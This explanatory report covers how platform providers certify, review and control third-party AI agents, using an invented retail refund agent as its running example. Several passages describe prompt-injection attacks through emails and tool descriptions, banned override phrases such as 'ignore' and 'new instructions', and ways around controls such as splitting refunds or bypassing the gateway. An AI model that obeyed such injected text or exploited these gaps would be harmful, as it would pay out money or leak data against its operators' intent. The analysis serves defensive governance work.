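# Certification and managed deployment of third-party AI agents by platform providers

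## Who builds agents for others, and where a platform provider can set conditions

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, rather than only producing text. Many organisations get their agents from an integrator, an outside firm that builds or installs agents for customers. Integrators build on the products of a platform provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, OpenAI or Anthropic. Other firms use the provider's cloud, models, business software or store to build, run or sell agents, so the provider can set conditions. It can certify the integrator, review the agent before offering it in a store, run the agent in an environment the provider controls, and impose minimum rules on permissions and records. How much these measures protect the customer depends on how the agent works and who controls each part of it.

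### The parts of an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. The system is built around a language model, which takes in and produces text. Without tools, the model can only recommend steps. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the user then has to carry out those steps, such as opening the calendar and sending the email, while the model guesses at the state of systems it cannot access.

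A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that looks up an order or makes a payment. The model writes a request with the tool's name and input values. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result as text, and the model picks the next step. A connector gives the agent access to an outside service such as a mailbox, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the MCP development kits passed 400 million by July 2026, a fourfold rise within the year. This figure gives an idea of the growth, but it doesn't measure how many connectors are in use, because automated builds download the same package many times.

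Most services require proof of permission before they respond. For an agent, that proof is usually an access token, a string of characters that the service issues once somebody has authorised the connection and that the software sends with each request in place of a password. Each token permits only certain actions, so one that covers reading orders cannot be used to cancel them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. A provider's systems can check tokens and tool lists, but autonomy is harder to check from outside because it depends largely on the instructions and human approval steps that the integrator sets.

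### A refund agent for a retailer

The running example is an invented mid-sized retailer that hires an integrator to automate refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through the retailer's payment service. It closely resembles a design that Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose for small and medium-sized companies in *The Integrator Advantage*, except that it also moves money. The proposed agent reads incoming email, works out what the customer wants, retrieves the order status and the relevant policy, and drafts a reply. In its first production stage, it needs a person's approval to send anything outside the company, and it must always hand over complaints, legal threats and price exceptions.

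Koch and Wellbrock also give a reason the retailer would want help. They argue that the bottleneck is often fitting a model safely into a company's work, rather than getting access to one. Fitting it in takes knowledge of the company's processes, older systems and access rights. Their paper presents a framework without new field data, and it is mainly about people an employer might hire or train. But an outside integrator sells much the same skills, and a retailer with a small IT staff may have no other way to get them.

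A refund agent can do more than mislead a customer, as a chatbot might, because a wrong tool call pays out money or alters a record. It can also give inconsistent outputs for the same case, which Koch and Wellbrock count among the risks. An ordinary refund program compares the purchase date with a rule and returns the same answer every time, so a successful demonstration before purchase gives the retailer better evidence about that program than about an agent.

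The email itself can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent reading it follow instructions its user did not give. A customer might write in white letters on a white background that a manager has already approved a full refund. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, hidden instructions in a stranger's email direct an agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

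David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this weakness persists. In SQL injection, a superficially similar flaw, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the integrator's instructions or from a stranger. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully eliminated, and he advises designers to limit what a deceived model can do. He recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's.

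Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the refund agent, because customers cannot issue refunds to themselves. If the retailer wants the agent anyway, it needs limits that an email cannot override. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, so these limits belong in the execution environment and the access to tools. Those two layers suit conventional, deterministic controls, which give the same result for the same input. A platform provider often operates both layers, which gives it much of its leverage.

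### From model developer to customer

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing agents among several groups:

- **Developers** make the underlying models, anticipate how others will use them and work on defences against injection.
- **Deployers** serve the agent to users. The Forum suggests that they isolate the environment in which it runs, apply least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), watch for anomalies and, where appropriate, keep audit logs, the records of what an agent did, for whom and under what authority.
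- **Tooling and harness providers** supply components that developers and deployers build in.
- **Third parties**, such as merchants and websites, run the services with which agents interact.
- **Users** decide what to use an agent for and how much access to grant it.

In the refund example, the integrator and the retailer share the deployer's role, since the integrator sets up the permissions and the retailer puts the agent to work on its customers' email. The payment service is a third party. The list has no separate entry for the company whose cloud runs the agent, or for a firm that builds agents to order. IMDA, however, revised its own chain in May 2026 to separate platform providers from the firms that develop systems and apps on them. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, has separate columns for the model provider, the cloud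 or platform provider, the agentic provider, the application developer and the customer. Microsoft more simply splits responsibility for the platform, the application and its usage between itself and "you", and "you" take on more as you move from finished software towards raw infrastructure. An integrator does not fit easily into this two-party scheme, because for the refund agent "you" could mean the integrator or the retailer, and each might assume that it means the other.

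Integrators take two commercial forms. A services firm builds or configures an agent for one customer, often inside that customer's accounts, and charges for the work. A publisher lists a finished agent or connector in a provider's store, where many customers can install it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs a partner network that is free to join, with one enrolment path for organisations that develop software and another for those that offer consulting, managed services or resale. A firm can take both paths.

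AWS has more than 140,000 partners worldwide, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN. That total covers partners of every kind, including training companies and hardware makers, so the number that build agents must be smaller. Even if only one in twenty did, there would be 7,000 of them, far too many for a provider to inspect each project closely.

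### What each party can see and control

The refund agent's parts lie with different companies, and none of them has the whole picture.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Usually none of this agent's traffic, if the model runs on another company's cloud | The model's resistance to injection; the documentation of its known weaknesses |
| Platform provider | The account that runs the agent; calls through its own services, within its rules on customer data | Isolation between customers; which calls go through; who may sell in its store |
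| Integrator | Instructions, code, tool settings and test results; live activity if the retailer allows it | The agent's design, its tools and its approval steps |
| Retailer | Emails, orders, payouts and complaints; the agent's logs if it has access to them | The refund policy; the tokens it grants and can revoke; the contract with the integrator |

The first two rows vary by service and by model. On Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers, AWS runs copies of the models in accounts that the developers cannot enter, so the developers normally cannot see prompts or responses. But some models are available only to customers who choose a setting that lets AWS share data with the model's developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that the company stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks, but for most OpenAI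 models it stores only traffic that a classifier flags.

Even with access to the content, the platform would often be unable to tell whether an agent's action was legitimate. An $80 refund on a genuine order looks the same to the platform whether the parcel went missing or an injected sentence prompted the payment. The retailer can check the delivery record, but it may know little about the agent's instructions and code. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers can be difficult to observe and control. It advises customers to ask for narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the supplier cannot offer these, it advises them to restrict the agent's access or look for another supplier.

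Large customers can do some of this work themselves. In a case study published by IMDA, the drug company MSD by default prevents agents built into its suppliers' software from acting outside that software. It is also adding enforcement at its own gateway, a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that can allow, block and record each call. MSD has 75,000 employees, and a smaller company such as a mid-sized retailer is more likely to depend on what the platform and the integrator supply.

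CoSAI considers a similar case, in which a chatbot exposes personal data after a prompt injection. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility, the platform provider for isolation between tenants, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. If responsibility for the refund agent is divided in the same way, much of its safety depends on the integrator, whose work the retailer is poorly placed to judge.

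### Four instruments

A platform provider can act on this problem at different stages. The earliest is when the retailer is choosing which firm to hire, and the provider can certify the firms. A partner badge may show that the integrator's staff passed examinations or that the firm has finished similar projects. It provides no information about the refund agent, because the agent has not been built yet.

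A listing review is the set of checks an agent or connector must pass before a provider's store offers it. If a publisher sold the refund agent as a finished product, the review would examine the agent itself. An agent that a services firm builds to order never enters a store, so in the retailer's case the review covers at most the ready-made parts, such as the mailbox connector.

A managed runtime is an environment, run by the provider, that applies controls to agents while they execute in it. The integrator cannot switch these controls off. The runtime can include a gateway. AWS states that its gateway intercepts every action an agent takes through it and evaluates the action outside the agent's code, so the outcome does not depend on how the integrator wrote the agent.

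Finally, the provider can set a baseline requirement that every agent or integrator in a given class must meet. It can do this by contract, for example by requiring integrators to log every payment, and then it relies on their compliance and the threat of exclusion. Or it can enforce the requirement technically, so that any call that breaks it fails. An example rule in AWS's documentation allows a user named "refund-agent" to process a refund only when the amount is below $500. If instructions injected through an email led the retailer's agent to attempt a $900 refund, the gateway would still block the call. Two $450 refunds would both pass, however, because the rule checks each call separately.

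In that illustration the customer picks the limit. It would become a baseline requirement if AWS insisted that every agent able to pay out money have one, but somebody would still have to choose a sensible figure. In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that drafts such rules from a company's own procedures and looks for conflicts among them. An AWS director told Millward that it gives "100 percent enforcement", but this means enforcing the rule as written, even if the limit is badly chosen. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told partners at the same event that customers need their help to put these tools in place. The integrator may well write the rules that bind its own agent, so its competence still matters where enforcement is automatic.

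### Agents that bypass the platform

These instruments work only if the integrator or the agent needs something that the provider controls, such as partner status, a place in the store, a model or computing power. An integrator can often do without these, for example by running a freely downloadable model on its own server with open-source agent software. One such package, OpenClaw, works through chat services like Telegram and Slack, and IMDA notes that it launched with limited security controls. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser as a person would, does not need a connector. It could log in to the retailer's order system with an employee's password, and no gateway would register its actions as tool calls.

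An agent can also bypass some of the controls. The refund agent might run in a managed runtime and use its listed tools through the gateway, but also call the payment service directly with a token stored in its code. AWS's assurance covers actions that go through the gateway. Whether the agent can act outside the gateway depends on which outgoing connections the runtime blocks and where the integrator stores the token.

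The payment service can still refuse or restrict a token wherever the agent runs, and so can the company whose software holds the retailer's orders. If that company is a platform provider, it has some leverage because it holds the data, even when it doesn't host the agent. Beyond that, the retailer has largely to protect itself. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for detecting unapproved AI tools and gives the cloud provider a supporting role, but a provider can do little to help against an agent that never connects to its systems.

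## Certifying the firm that builds the agent

Platform providers offer partner certifications to help customers such as the retailer choose an integrator. The provider checks a firm against a list of criteria, then gives it a badge and a directory listing, often with marketing money and introductions to customers. Julia Chen, who leads AWS's partner programmes, says in CRN's *AWS Launches ‘Important’ Agentic AI Competency To Elevate Partners* that 87% of customers consider these badges when picking a partner, though the figure comes from AWS's own study.

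AWS calls its certifications competencies. It launched one for generative AI in March 2024, according to Channel Dive. According to TechTarget's *AWS partner competency asks for GenAI tech, business skills*, services firms could expect to spend months obtaining it, and 32 of them made up the first batch. On 30 November 2025 AWS (2025) renamed it the AI Competency and added three categories for agents. Agentic AI Consulting Services covers firms that advise on agents and build them for customers, Agentic AI Applications covers finished agents, and Agentic AI Tools covers software for building and managing them. The retailer's integrator would normally apply under Consulting Services.

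Dally, Rojo and Butler count 60 launch partners in *New Agentic AI Categories for AWS AI Competency Partners*, more than for any earlier AWS specialisation. The partners include consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, the database company MongoDB, and Anthropic, so a retailer can learn little from the badge without checking the category. For 2026, AWS offered $25,000 in marketing funds to each partner that passed in an agentic category, on top of the $50,000 for the AI specialisation itself.

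### From application to badge

A services firm must reach the Advanced tier of AWS's partner network before it can apply. A software firm must instead pass a Foundational Technical Review, AWS's basic check of a product. AWS then directs applicants to a validation checklist in Partner Central, a portal that requires a partner login, so the retailer cannot readily look up the criteria behind the AI badge.

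AWS does publish the checklists for some other competencies, which show the form such a checklist takes. One covers consultancies in DevOps, the practice of building, releasing and running software in one largely automated process. Its February 2026 version requires at least four holders of associate-level AWS certificates and four holders of the professional DevOps certificate (AWS, 2026). The applicant fills in a spreadsheet comparing its work with every item on the list. It also documents four projects for different customers, all in production and from the past 18 months. At least two need a public case study, which may leave out the customer's name. Reviewers from AWS and an outside firm then examine the documents and question the applicant's engineers.

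Some of the items would matter for a refund agent. An integrator must have a procedure that gives accounts only "the minimum privileges necessary", and each employee who enters a customer's AWS account must use their own credentials. The integrator must also switch on CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, in every region and protect the records from accidental deletion. As proof, AWS accepts the written procedures and a description of how the firm applied them in one of the four projects. The firm could still hold its badge if access was looser in the other three. A firm can skip this evidence if a separate AWS review of its projects found no outstanding high-risk issues.

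The applicant also chooses which projects to submit. Suppose an integrator has finished 50, of which five have serious flaws. It can submit four of the 45 sound ones and pass. If AWS drew four at random instead, the integrator could no longer be sure of hiding its worst work, though with such a small sample AWS would have only about a 35% chance of finding a flawed project.

The nearest public source of requirements that mention agents directly is the "Agentic AI" item in the Security Competency checklist (AWS, 2026). It applies to security products that protect other firms' agents, so the retailer's integrator would not have to meet it. A vendor can qualify on identity, where the product must enforce users' permissions so that agents act "with minimum required privileges", or on threat detection, where it must monitor agents for unauthorised behaviour and supply "comprehensive audit trails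 of agent operations and security events". The closest requirement to human oversight is that the product should catch agents' attempts to manipulate human operators, which is different from having a person approve a payout. For most of these functions, AWS asks only for a written description of the technical solution, not a demonstration against an attack.

To keep the DevOps badge, a firm must stay at the Advanced tier and keep its offering listed as active. If it fails either condition, it has six months to recover before it loses the badge. Neither condition involves a review of the firm's newer projects, although AWS may revoke the badge at any time at its sole discretion.

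Since the agentic launch, AWS has also used an AI agent to check applications for the AI specialisation and give applicants immediate feedback. Dally and colleagues report that this cuts processing time by up to 70%, which small firms facing months of paperwork will welcome. But they do not report how often the automated check passes weak applicants or rejects good ones. Immediate feedback may also lead applicants to improve their answers more than the work those answers describe.

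### The claim that certified partners are faster

AWS vice president Ruba Borno, quoted by Dally and colleagues, promotes the competency by saying that customers of AI Competency partners put solutions into production 25% faster. CRN reports two other versions of the claim. AWS says that projects with a certified partner launch 30 days sooner on average, and Chen says that the partners' customers are 25% more likely to take a project from proof of concept, a small trial of an idea, into production.

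The two statements about speed would be consistent if a project without a certified partner took about 120 days, since 30 days is a quarter of that. The likelihood of reaching production is a separate measure, although AWS gives the same number for it. AWS does not give a sample size, describe the comparison group or define when a project starts for any of the three claims.

Better firms may be more likely to apply and pass. If the AI checklist resembles the published ones, AWS admits only firms that have already put several projects into production. Such firms would probably be faster than average even if they learned nothing from certification. Their customers may differ too, because companies that hire Accenture may have larger budgets and tidier data. Certified firms also get help from AWS's staff, which may account for some of the advantage. Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of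 Caylent, one of the launch partners, told CRN that the badge lets his firm work alongside AWS's own generative AI architects and so move faster with customers.

The agentic categories were also brand new when Borno made the claim, so the figures must come largely from projects by firms certified under the earlier generative AI criteria. A fairer test would compare firms that narrowly passed with firms that narrowly failed, on projects of similar size. The retailer would learn little about safety even from a sound result, because an integrator can launch a refund agent a month earlier by skipping the tests with malicious emails.

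### Microsoft and Google Cloud

Microsoft has a designation for industry-specific AI software, which concerns publishers more than firms that build to order. Under Microsoft's *Requirements for becoming a Solutions Partner with certified software for Industry AI*, a publisher must first show commercial success over twelve months, through either $1 million in sales on Microsoft's marketplace or 30 marketplace transactions spread over eight customers. A transaction must be worth at least $100 to count, so the 30 could total as little as $3,000. The publisher must also submit at least two pieces of customer evidence, such as case studies.

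The software must be technically compatible with the Microsoft product it was built on. It must also pass an audit showing that it uses at least one Microsoft AI capability, such as an industry-specific agent for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The designation is thus based on past sales, customer evidence and technical fit. A refund agent could meet the AI requirement by using Microsoft's tools as intended and still issue a refund in response to instructions injected through an email.

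Google Cloud sets a lower bar for its AI Agent Ecosystem Program, which is open to selected software firms and integrators. The agent must:

- address a specific goal;
- use Google's Gemini or another model from Google's catalogue;
- run on Google Cloud;
- use further services from Vertex AI, Google's AI development platform, or belong to a firm that plans to adopt them.

These technical requirements do not include a staff examination, a record of past projects or a security test. Google offers partners engineering guidance and joint selling in return, and the guidance may well improve some agents. But membership mainly shows that a firm has built something on Google's platform.

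### What the provider gains

These criteria also reflect what the providers sell. In its DevOps checklist, AWS asks applicants to estimate how much revenue each project brings AWS per year, to explain what their practice can do only with AWS, and to describe when they involve AWS's salespeople. A publisher can meet Microsoft's commercial test if its customers commit to spending enough on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. AWS has put more than $115 million into the AI Competency since 2024, according to Dally and colleagues, and presumably expects a return in cloud usage. AWS also advertises what partners can earn. Channel Dive reports that a study AWS commissioned from the research firm Omdia, based on interviews with 35 partners, found that partners can earn more than $7 for each dollar spent on AWS.

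But AWS's reputation gives it a reason to be careful about which firms it certifies, at least where customers would notice a failure. If AWS sends the retailer to an incompetent firm and the project collapses, AWS loses the retailer's spending and probably some of its trust. A large fraud through a certified integrator's agent would embarrass AWS. AWS has less reason to act on failures that are harder to notice. An agent that wrongly approves one refund in a hundred costs the retailer money every week, while the retailer's cloud usage continues as before. An honest integrator might also advise the retailer that an ordinary program could handle most refunds without an agent. That advice would bring AWS little AI revenue, and the integrator could not use the project as a case study for an AI badge.

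### Certified installers in the payment-card industry

The payment-card industry has more than a decade of experience certifying integrators. Small shops commonly hire outside firms to install their card terminals and the software behind them, and those firms often keep remote access to provide support. Visa's *Acquirers Must Ensure Small Merchants Meet New Data Security Program Compliance Requirements* (October 2015) reported that forensic investigators looking into breaches had found installers using default or shared login names, without two-factor authentication or regular password changes. This exposed shops to malware that could steal card data. Visa's later Q&A document, *Small Merchant Security Program Requirements*, associated 80% of small-merchant breaches with insecure installation and servicing by such firms.

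The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which sets security standards for card payments, started its Qualified Integrators and Resellers (QIR) programme in 2012. Under its *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Integrators and Resellers (QIRs)* (2015), a company needed either a year's experience of installing applications or three completed engagements. It had to employ at least one person who had taken the council's course and passed the exam, which candidates could retake as often as they liked. It also had to run background checks on those employees, accept audits at the council's discretion and requalify every three years.

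The QIR programme required a qualified employee to complete an implementation statement for each installation, confirming that the company had set up the software in a way that supported the card industry's security standard. The customer had to receive a copy within ten business days. In this respect the programme went further than AWS's published checklist, under which a consultancy documents four projects of its own choosing. A similar statement for the refund agent could list its permissions and payout limit, so that the retailer could hold the integrator to them.

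Visa made the programme compulsory for small merchants in the United States and Canada. It could not directly compel the merchants, so it imposed the duty on acquirers, the banks and processors that handle their card payments. Newly signed small merchants were to use only QIR firms from 31 March 2016, and existing ones from 31 January 2017. Acquirers objected, and Visa relaxed the earlier deadline, as Digital Transactions' *Visa Tweaks a Deadline, but Proceeds With PCI Compliance Plan* reported. Acquirers then only had to tell merchants about the coming rule by March 2016. The rule did not apply to merchants that did their own installation, and acquirers could also exempt merchants with simple terminals that had no internet connection.

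There were too few certified installers. Visa acknowledged in its Q&A that the list was very short, and it had negotiated half-price training at $197.50 a place to lengthen it. In PCI SSC's *Council Adds Training to Bolster Secure Payment Application Installation*, the council's training director counted 370 companies and nearly 1,000 certified professionals, while thousands of software vendors supplied payment applications. Visa also announced that it would not proactively enforce or measure compliance at individual merchants. An acquirer risked a penalty mainly if investigators traced a breach to a merchant's non-compliance. Shortly before the January 2017 deadline, Digital Transactions reported that nobody was enforcing the requirement and that vast numbers of firms were ignoring it.

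In March 2018 the council made the certificate cheaper and easier to obtain. Its certification director, Gill Woodcock, explained the changes to Goodspeed (2018) in *The QIR Program is Changing*. The price fell to $100, about a quarter of the full price that Visa's discount implies. A shorter online course focused on the leading causes of breaches: insecure remote access, weak passwords and unpatched software. The council also began to certify individuals instead of companies, with annual renewal, because, Woodcock said, people take their knowledge with them when they change employers. But sharing a remote login is a company practice, and a newly trained technician may not have the authority to end it.

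The programme still exists and is listed among the training programmes in PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In 2023 the council tied it to a newer standard for payment software, according to PCI SSC's *Updates to the Qualified Integrator and Reseller (QIR) Program* (2023). Candidates take an online course of one and a half to two hours and a 30-question multiple-choice exam, according to PCI SSC's *Qualified Integrators and Resellers (QIR) Program*. The council's public directory, PCI SSC's *Qualified Integrators and Resellers*, carries a warning that the council "does not endorse these security professionals or their business processes or practices".

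It is hard to tell whether the programme prevented breaches, because Visa's 80% describes installers in general. A proper test would compare breach rates between shops with certified installers and shops with uncertified ones. AWS would also have run into the shortage if it had announced in November 2025 that only its certified agentic partners could build agents that pay out money. Customers would have had 60 firms to choose from, a tiny fraction of AWS's partner network, and some of those sell databases or development tools. AWS could check compliance more easily than Visa could, since many of the agents run in its own data centres, but it would still need to know which firm had built each one.

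## Reviewing agents before a business marketplace lists them

Suppose the integrator becomes a publisher and offers its refund agent to other retailers, so the agent has to pass a listing review. The publisher builds the agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot in Outlook, Word and Teams, and submits it to Microsoft's marketplace. A customer-service employee opens a complaint and asks the agent to handle it. The agent looks up the order, proposes a refund and pays it once the employee agrees.

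Microsoft's marketplace policies (Microsoft, 2024) set the rules for such agents. The header is still dated August 2024, but by June 2026 Microsoft had added rules on Agent 365, its newer system for listing and supervising an organisation's agents.

### From registration to listing

The publisher first opens an account in Partner Center, Microsoft's portal for partners. Microsoft checks the publisher's email address, the applicant's employment and the business itself. The publisher then links the agent's registration to this account, which Microsoft calls publisher verification. This step is free, usually takes a few minutes, and adds a blue badge to the listing and to the prompt that asks users to grant access. The badge makes it harder for a fraudster to pass off an agent as a well-known company's product, but the retailer can't judge the agent's quality from it, since a genuine company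 can release a badly built agent.

The publisher must also complete an attestation, a questionnaire that covers more than 80 factors, such as how the product stores data and which security standards it meets. Most publishers finish it in an hour or less. Microsoft's analysts look for inconsistent answers and broken links, but the company "does not independently verify the information submitted", so it would not check a publisher's claim that it deletes customers' emails after 30 days. The answers still have some use, because Microsoft publishes them and the retailer can hold the publisher to them. The publisher must renew the attestation every year, and Microsoft can revoke it over a misleading answer. A publisher that wants a closer check can apply for Microsoft 365 Certification, a separate audit.

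The publisher then uploads the agent's package. Its central file, the manifest, describes the agent and what it can do. Before submitting, publishers can run the same package validation service that Microsoft uses, which saves both sides time on formatting errors. Running it early also lets a dishonest publisher adjust a package until it passes the automated checks.

After that, a person tests the product. Microsoft's *Introduction* to publishing in the Teams store describes the process for Teams apps, which is much the same for agents. A validator tries out the functions on desktop, web and mobile, and Microsoft aims to send a report within 24 working hours. The report separates required fixes, suggestions and "blockers", which prevent further testing. The validator may find new faults once the publisher removes a blocker, so approval can take several rounds.

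Much of this testing concerns quality of service. Microsoft's *Validation guidelines for agents* requires an agent to respond within two seconds half of the time and within nine seconds 99% of the time, and to give a meaningful response to 999 calls out of 1,000. Responses must also be accurate, and the publisher supplies at least one prompt for each of the agent's functions to help show this. If the refund agent can find an order, check the refund policy and issue a payment, the publisher could satisfy this rule with three prompts it wrote itself.

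Microsoft also runs responsible-AI checks on declarative agents, which add instructions and tools to Copilot and use the same models. It checks the manifest when the publisher submits it and runs further checks whenever the agent processes a user's prompt. An agent can fail if it encourages harmful acts, provokes arguments, infringes copyright or tries to bypass the model's guidelines. Microsoft's example of a failure is CityRanker, a travel assistant instructed to promote cities known for extremist groups and suggest that users join them. Few real publishers would submit anything so obviously harmful. An instruction such as "trust the customer's account of what happened" would probably pass, although it could cost a retailer a lot of money.

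Microsoft has stricter rules for its Security Store, which sells agents to companies' security teams. Packages in the store must pass security scans, which can include a search for vulnerabilities in the agent. The refund agent falls under sections 1140.3 and 1140.9 of the policies, and neither section requires such a scan or a test with injected text.

### What Microsoft's agent rules prevent and miss

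Section 1140.3 requires an agent to call outside servers over HTTPS with TLS 1.2 or later, which encrypts the traffic so that others on the network can't read or alter it. The calls may not redirect, and they must go to a server on the publisher's own verified domain. The domain rule prevents a package from quietly sending order data to an unknown server, and it connects each call to a company that Microsoft has checked.

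The package does not show what the publisher's server does with the data afterwards. The server could pass customers' emails to another firm, and the agent's own calls would still comply. The domain rule may also create a risk. Read literally, it stops the agent from calling the payment service directly, because that service has its own domain. The publisher's server would have to forward each payment request, and it might then hold payment tokens for every retailer that bought the agent. An attacker who broke into that server could reach all of those tokens.

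Section 1140.9 requires an agent to get the user's explicit permission before making "any server calls" through an API (an interface through which one program calls another) or MCP. The Microsoft guidelines that explain this section require permission only for calls that create, update or delete something. The policy would require the refund agent to ask before looking up an order, while the guidelines would require it to ask only before paying. The narrower rule seems more practical, because employees who have to approve every look-up will soon click without reading.

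The publisher's labels partly determine whether Copilot asks before using a tool. For an MCP tool, the label is readOnlyHint, which the publisher must set to false if the tool can change anything. If the publisher wrongly labels the payment tool as read-only, Copilot might pay without asking. Under the MCP specification, software should treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*.

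A validator would probably notice if a payment went through without a request for permission. A missing request is harder to notice when a tool usually reads and only sometimes writes. For example, one function in the guidelines returns a list of recommendations and creates one if it finds none. The guidelines classify this function as consequential, so it needs permission. But if the publisher mislabelled it and the test account always contained recommendations, the validator would never see it write.

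The content of the permission request matters too. Under the guidelines, "Do you want to proceed with creating a new order?" counts as a clear request. If a refund agent asked a similar question, the employee would not see the amount or the recipient. Section 1140.3 might even discourage the publisher from adding them, because it prohibits agents from sending users "financial transaction details" through a chat. Microsoft presumably meant purchases, but the section does not define the phrase, so a cautious publisher might leave out the amount, which is what the employee most needs to see. The problem is more basic when an agent works through the retailer's inbox overnight, because no employee is there to give permission.

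The manifest itself can carry an attack. A model reads each tool's description to decide which tool to use, so whoever writes the description can insert an instruction. For example, the description of a delivery look-up tool might contain an instruction to include the customer's payment details in each query. In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published a walk-through of an attack that targets MCP tools, which it considers the fastest-growing part of the agent supply chain (Microsoft, 2026).

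Section 1140.9 therefore bans manifests from containing instruction-like phrases such as "ignore", "new instructions" and "if the user says X". It also bans URLs, emojis and hidden characters from any text that may influence the model. Microsoft's *Validation guidelines for Copilot agents* already contained these bans in 2024. The ban on hidden characters is the most useful, because a program can find every hidden character and honest publishers seldom need to use any.

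The list of phrases is easier to evade. The sentence "Refund requests that mention a manager already have approval" contains none of the examples and could do a lot of damage. The ban can also hinder honest publishers, because the guidelines extend it to the instructions of declarative agents, where the refund agent's publisher has good reason to write "if the user says the parcel never arrived, check the delivery record".

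Declarative agents are not allowed to discover new tools on an MCP server while they run, so the publisher cannot add a tool after the review without changing the package. However, the publisher can still change the code behind an existing tool. Manifest checks also do not cover the emails that the refund agent will read.

Section 1140.4 requires publishers to provide test accounts that work for as long as the agent remains in the store. The policies are inconsistent about which agents this covers, since the introduction to section 1140 applies it to all agents for Copilot and section 1140.9 applies it only to those developed from an existing app. Microsoft runs daily automated tests on apps in the Teams store and may remove an app if its test credentials have expired. These tests should catch agents that have stopped working or that their publishers have abandoned. But publishers know which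 account Microsoft uses, and a dishonest publisher could program its server to respond differently to that account.

If the publisher changes the package, it must submit the new version for another review. Customers then receive the update automatically, unless it needs new permissions, in which case an administrator must approve it. But many important changes don't change the package. Microsoft warns developers that new prompts, models and settings can alter an agent's results, "often immediately and across tenants", meaning for many customers at once. This matters most for custom engine agents, because their publishers choose the software and model they run on and can replace the model without submitting anything. Microsoft requires a new certification for some of its business apps within six months of the last publication, but the agent rules set no such deadline.

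### Salesforce's security test

Salesforce's review is closer to a conventional security test. Salesforce runs AgentExchange, a store for apps and agents that work with its business software. If the retailer keeps its orders and complaints in Salesforce, the publisher could sell the refund agent on AgentExchange as a managed package, a bundle of code and settings that customers install in their own Salesforce accounts. According to Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works*, managed packages must pass the review before the publisher can distribute them through the store.

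The publisher first tests the product, both by hand and with the automated scanners that Salesforce prescribes for that type of product. One recommended tool finds code that fails to check whether a user may view or change a record. The publisher must fix each problem a scanner flags or explain why it is a false alarm. Salesforce warns that applicants who skip this testing rarely pass the review.

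The publisher then submits the scan reports and explanations, along with user documentation, a complete test environment and logins for every connected system, as Salesforce's *Required Materials for Security Review Submission* lists. It also pays a fee unless the product is free. Salesforce typically takes one to two weeks to check that the submission is complete, and its security team needs another three to four weeks for the first test. A publisher that passes the first test can expect to wait four to six weeks in total.

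During the test, the security team looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It typically follows the data to decide what to examine, which for the refund agent should lead to the publisher's server and the payment connection. Salesforce calls the test "black-box" and "time-limited", so the testers work mainly from the outside and stop after a set time. They then approve the product or send the publisher a report on the types of problem they found. The publisher fixes the problems, runs the scanners again and resubmits. The retest takes another two to three weeks.

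Salesforce tells publishers to treat the findings in that report as "representative examples of the types of issues you must fix", because the testers cannot list every instance and sometimes miss whole types of problem at first. If the testers report one screen where a user can see other people's orders, the publisher has to search the whole product for similar screens. Approval means that the testers found nothing in the time they had that was serious enough to reject the product. Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023) therefore offers no guarantee of a product's security.

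Salesforce has additional rules for products built on Agentforce, its platform for agents. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires publishers to document whether each custom action suits agents that serve employees or agents that serve customers, and whether it returns public or nonpublic data. If the retailer reads this documentation, it can avoid giving a customer-facing agent an action that returns other people's orders. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* bans passwords and other secrets from prompts, a sensible rule because a user may be able to trick a model into repeating its prompt. It also bans prompts that ask users for passwords or access keys.

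These rules prevent particular leaks, but they offer less protection against an injected sentence that causes the agent to misuse an action it is allowed to take. A good tester might well try such an injection, but Salesforce does not mention prompt injection in its description of the review.

Later versions of a package can inherit an earlier approval, which spares publishers another wait of several weeks each time. Salesforce advises publishers to submit major or minor versions for review, because inheritance from a small patch is limited. Inheritance suits ordinary code better than prompts, since changing one sentence in a prompt can affect every refund decision an agent makes.

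### AWS and Google Cloud

When AWS began listing agents in its marketplace in July 2025, it promised its partners simpler sales and flexible pricing (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *AI agent products*, a publisher can either host the agent itself and let customers reach it through an API, or supply a container, a package of software that customers run in their own AWS environment.

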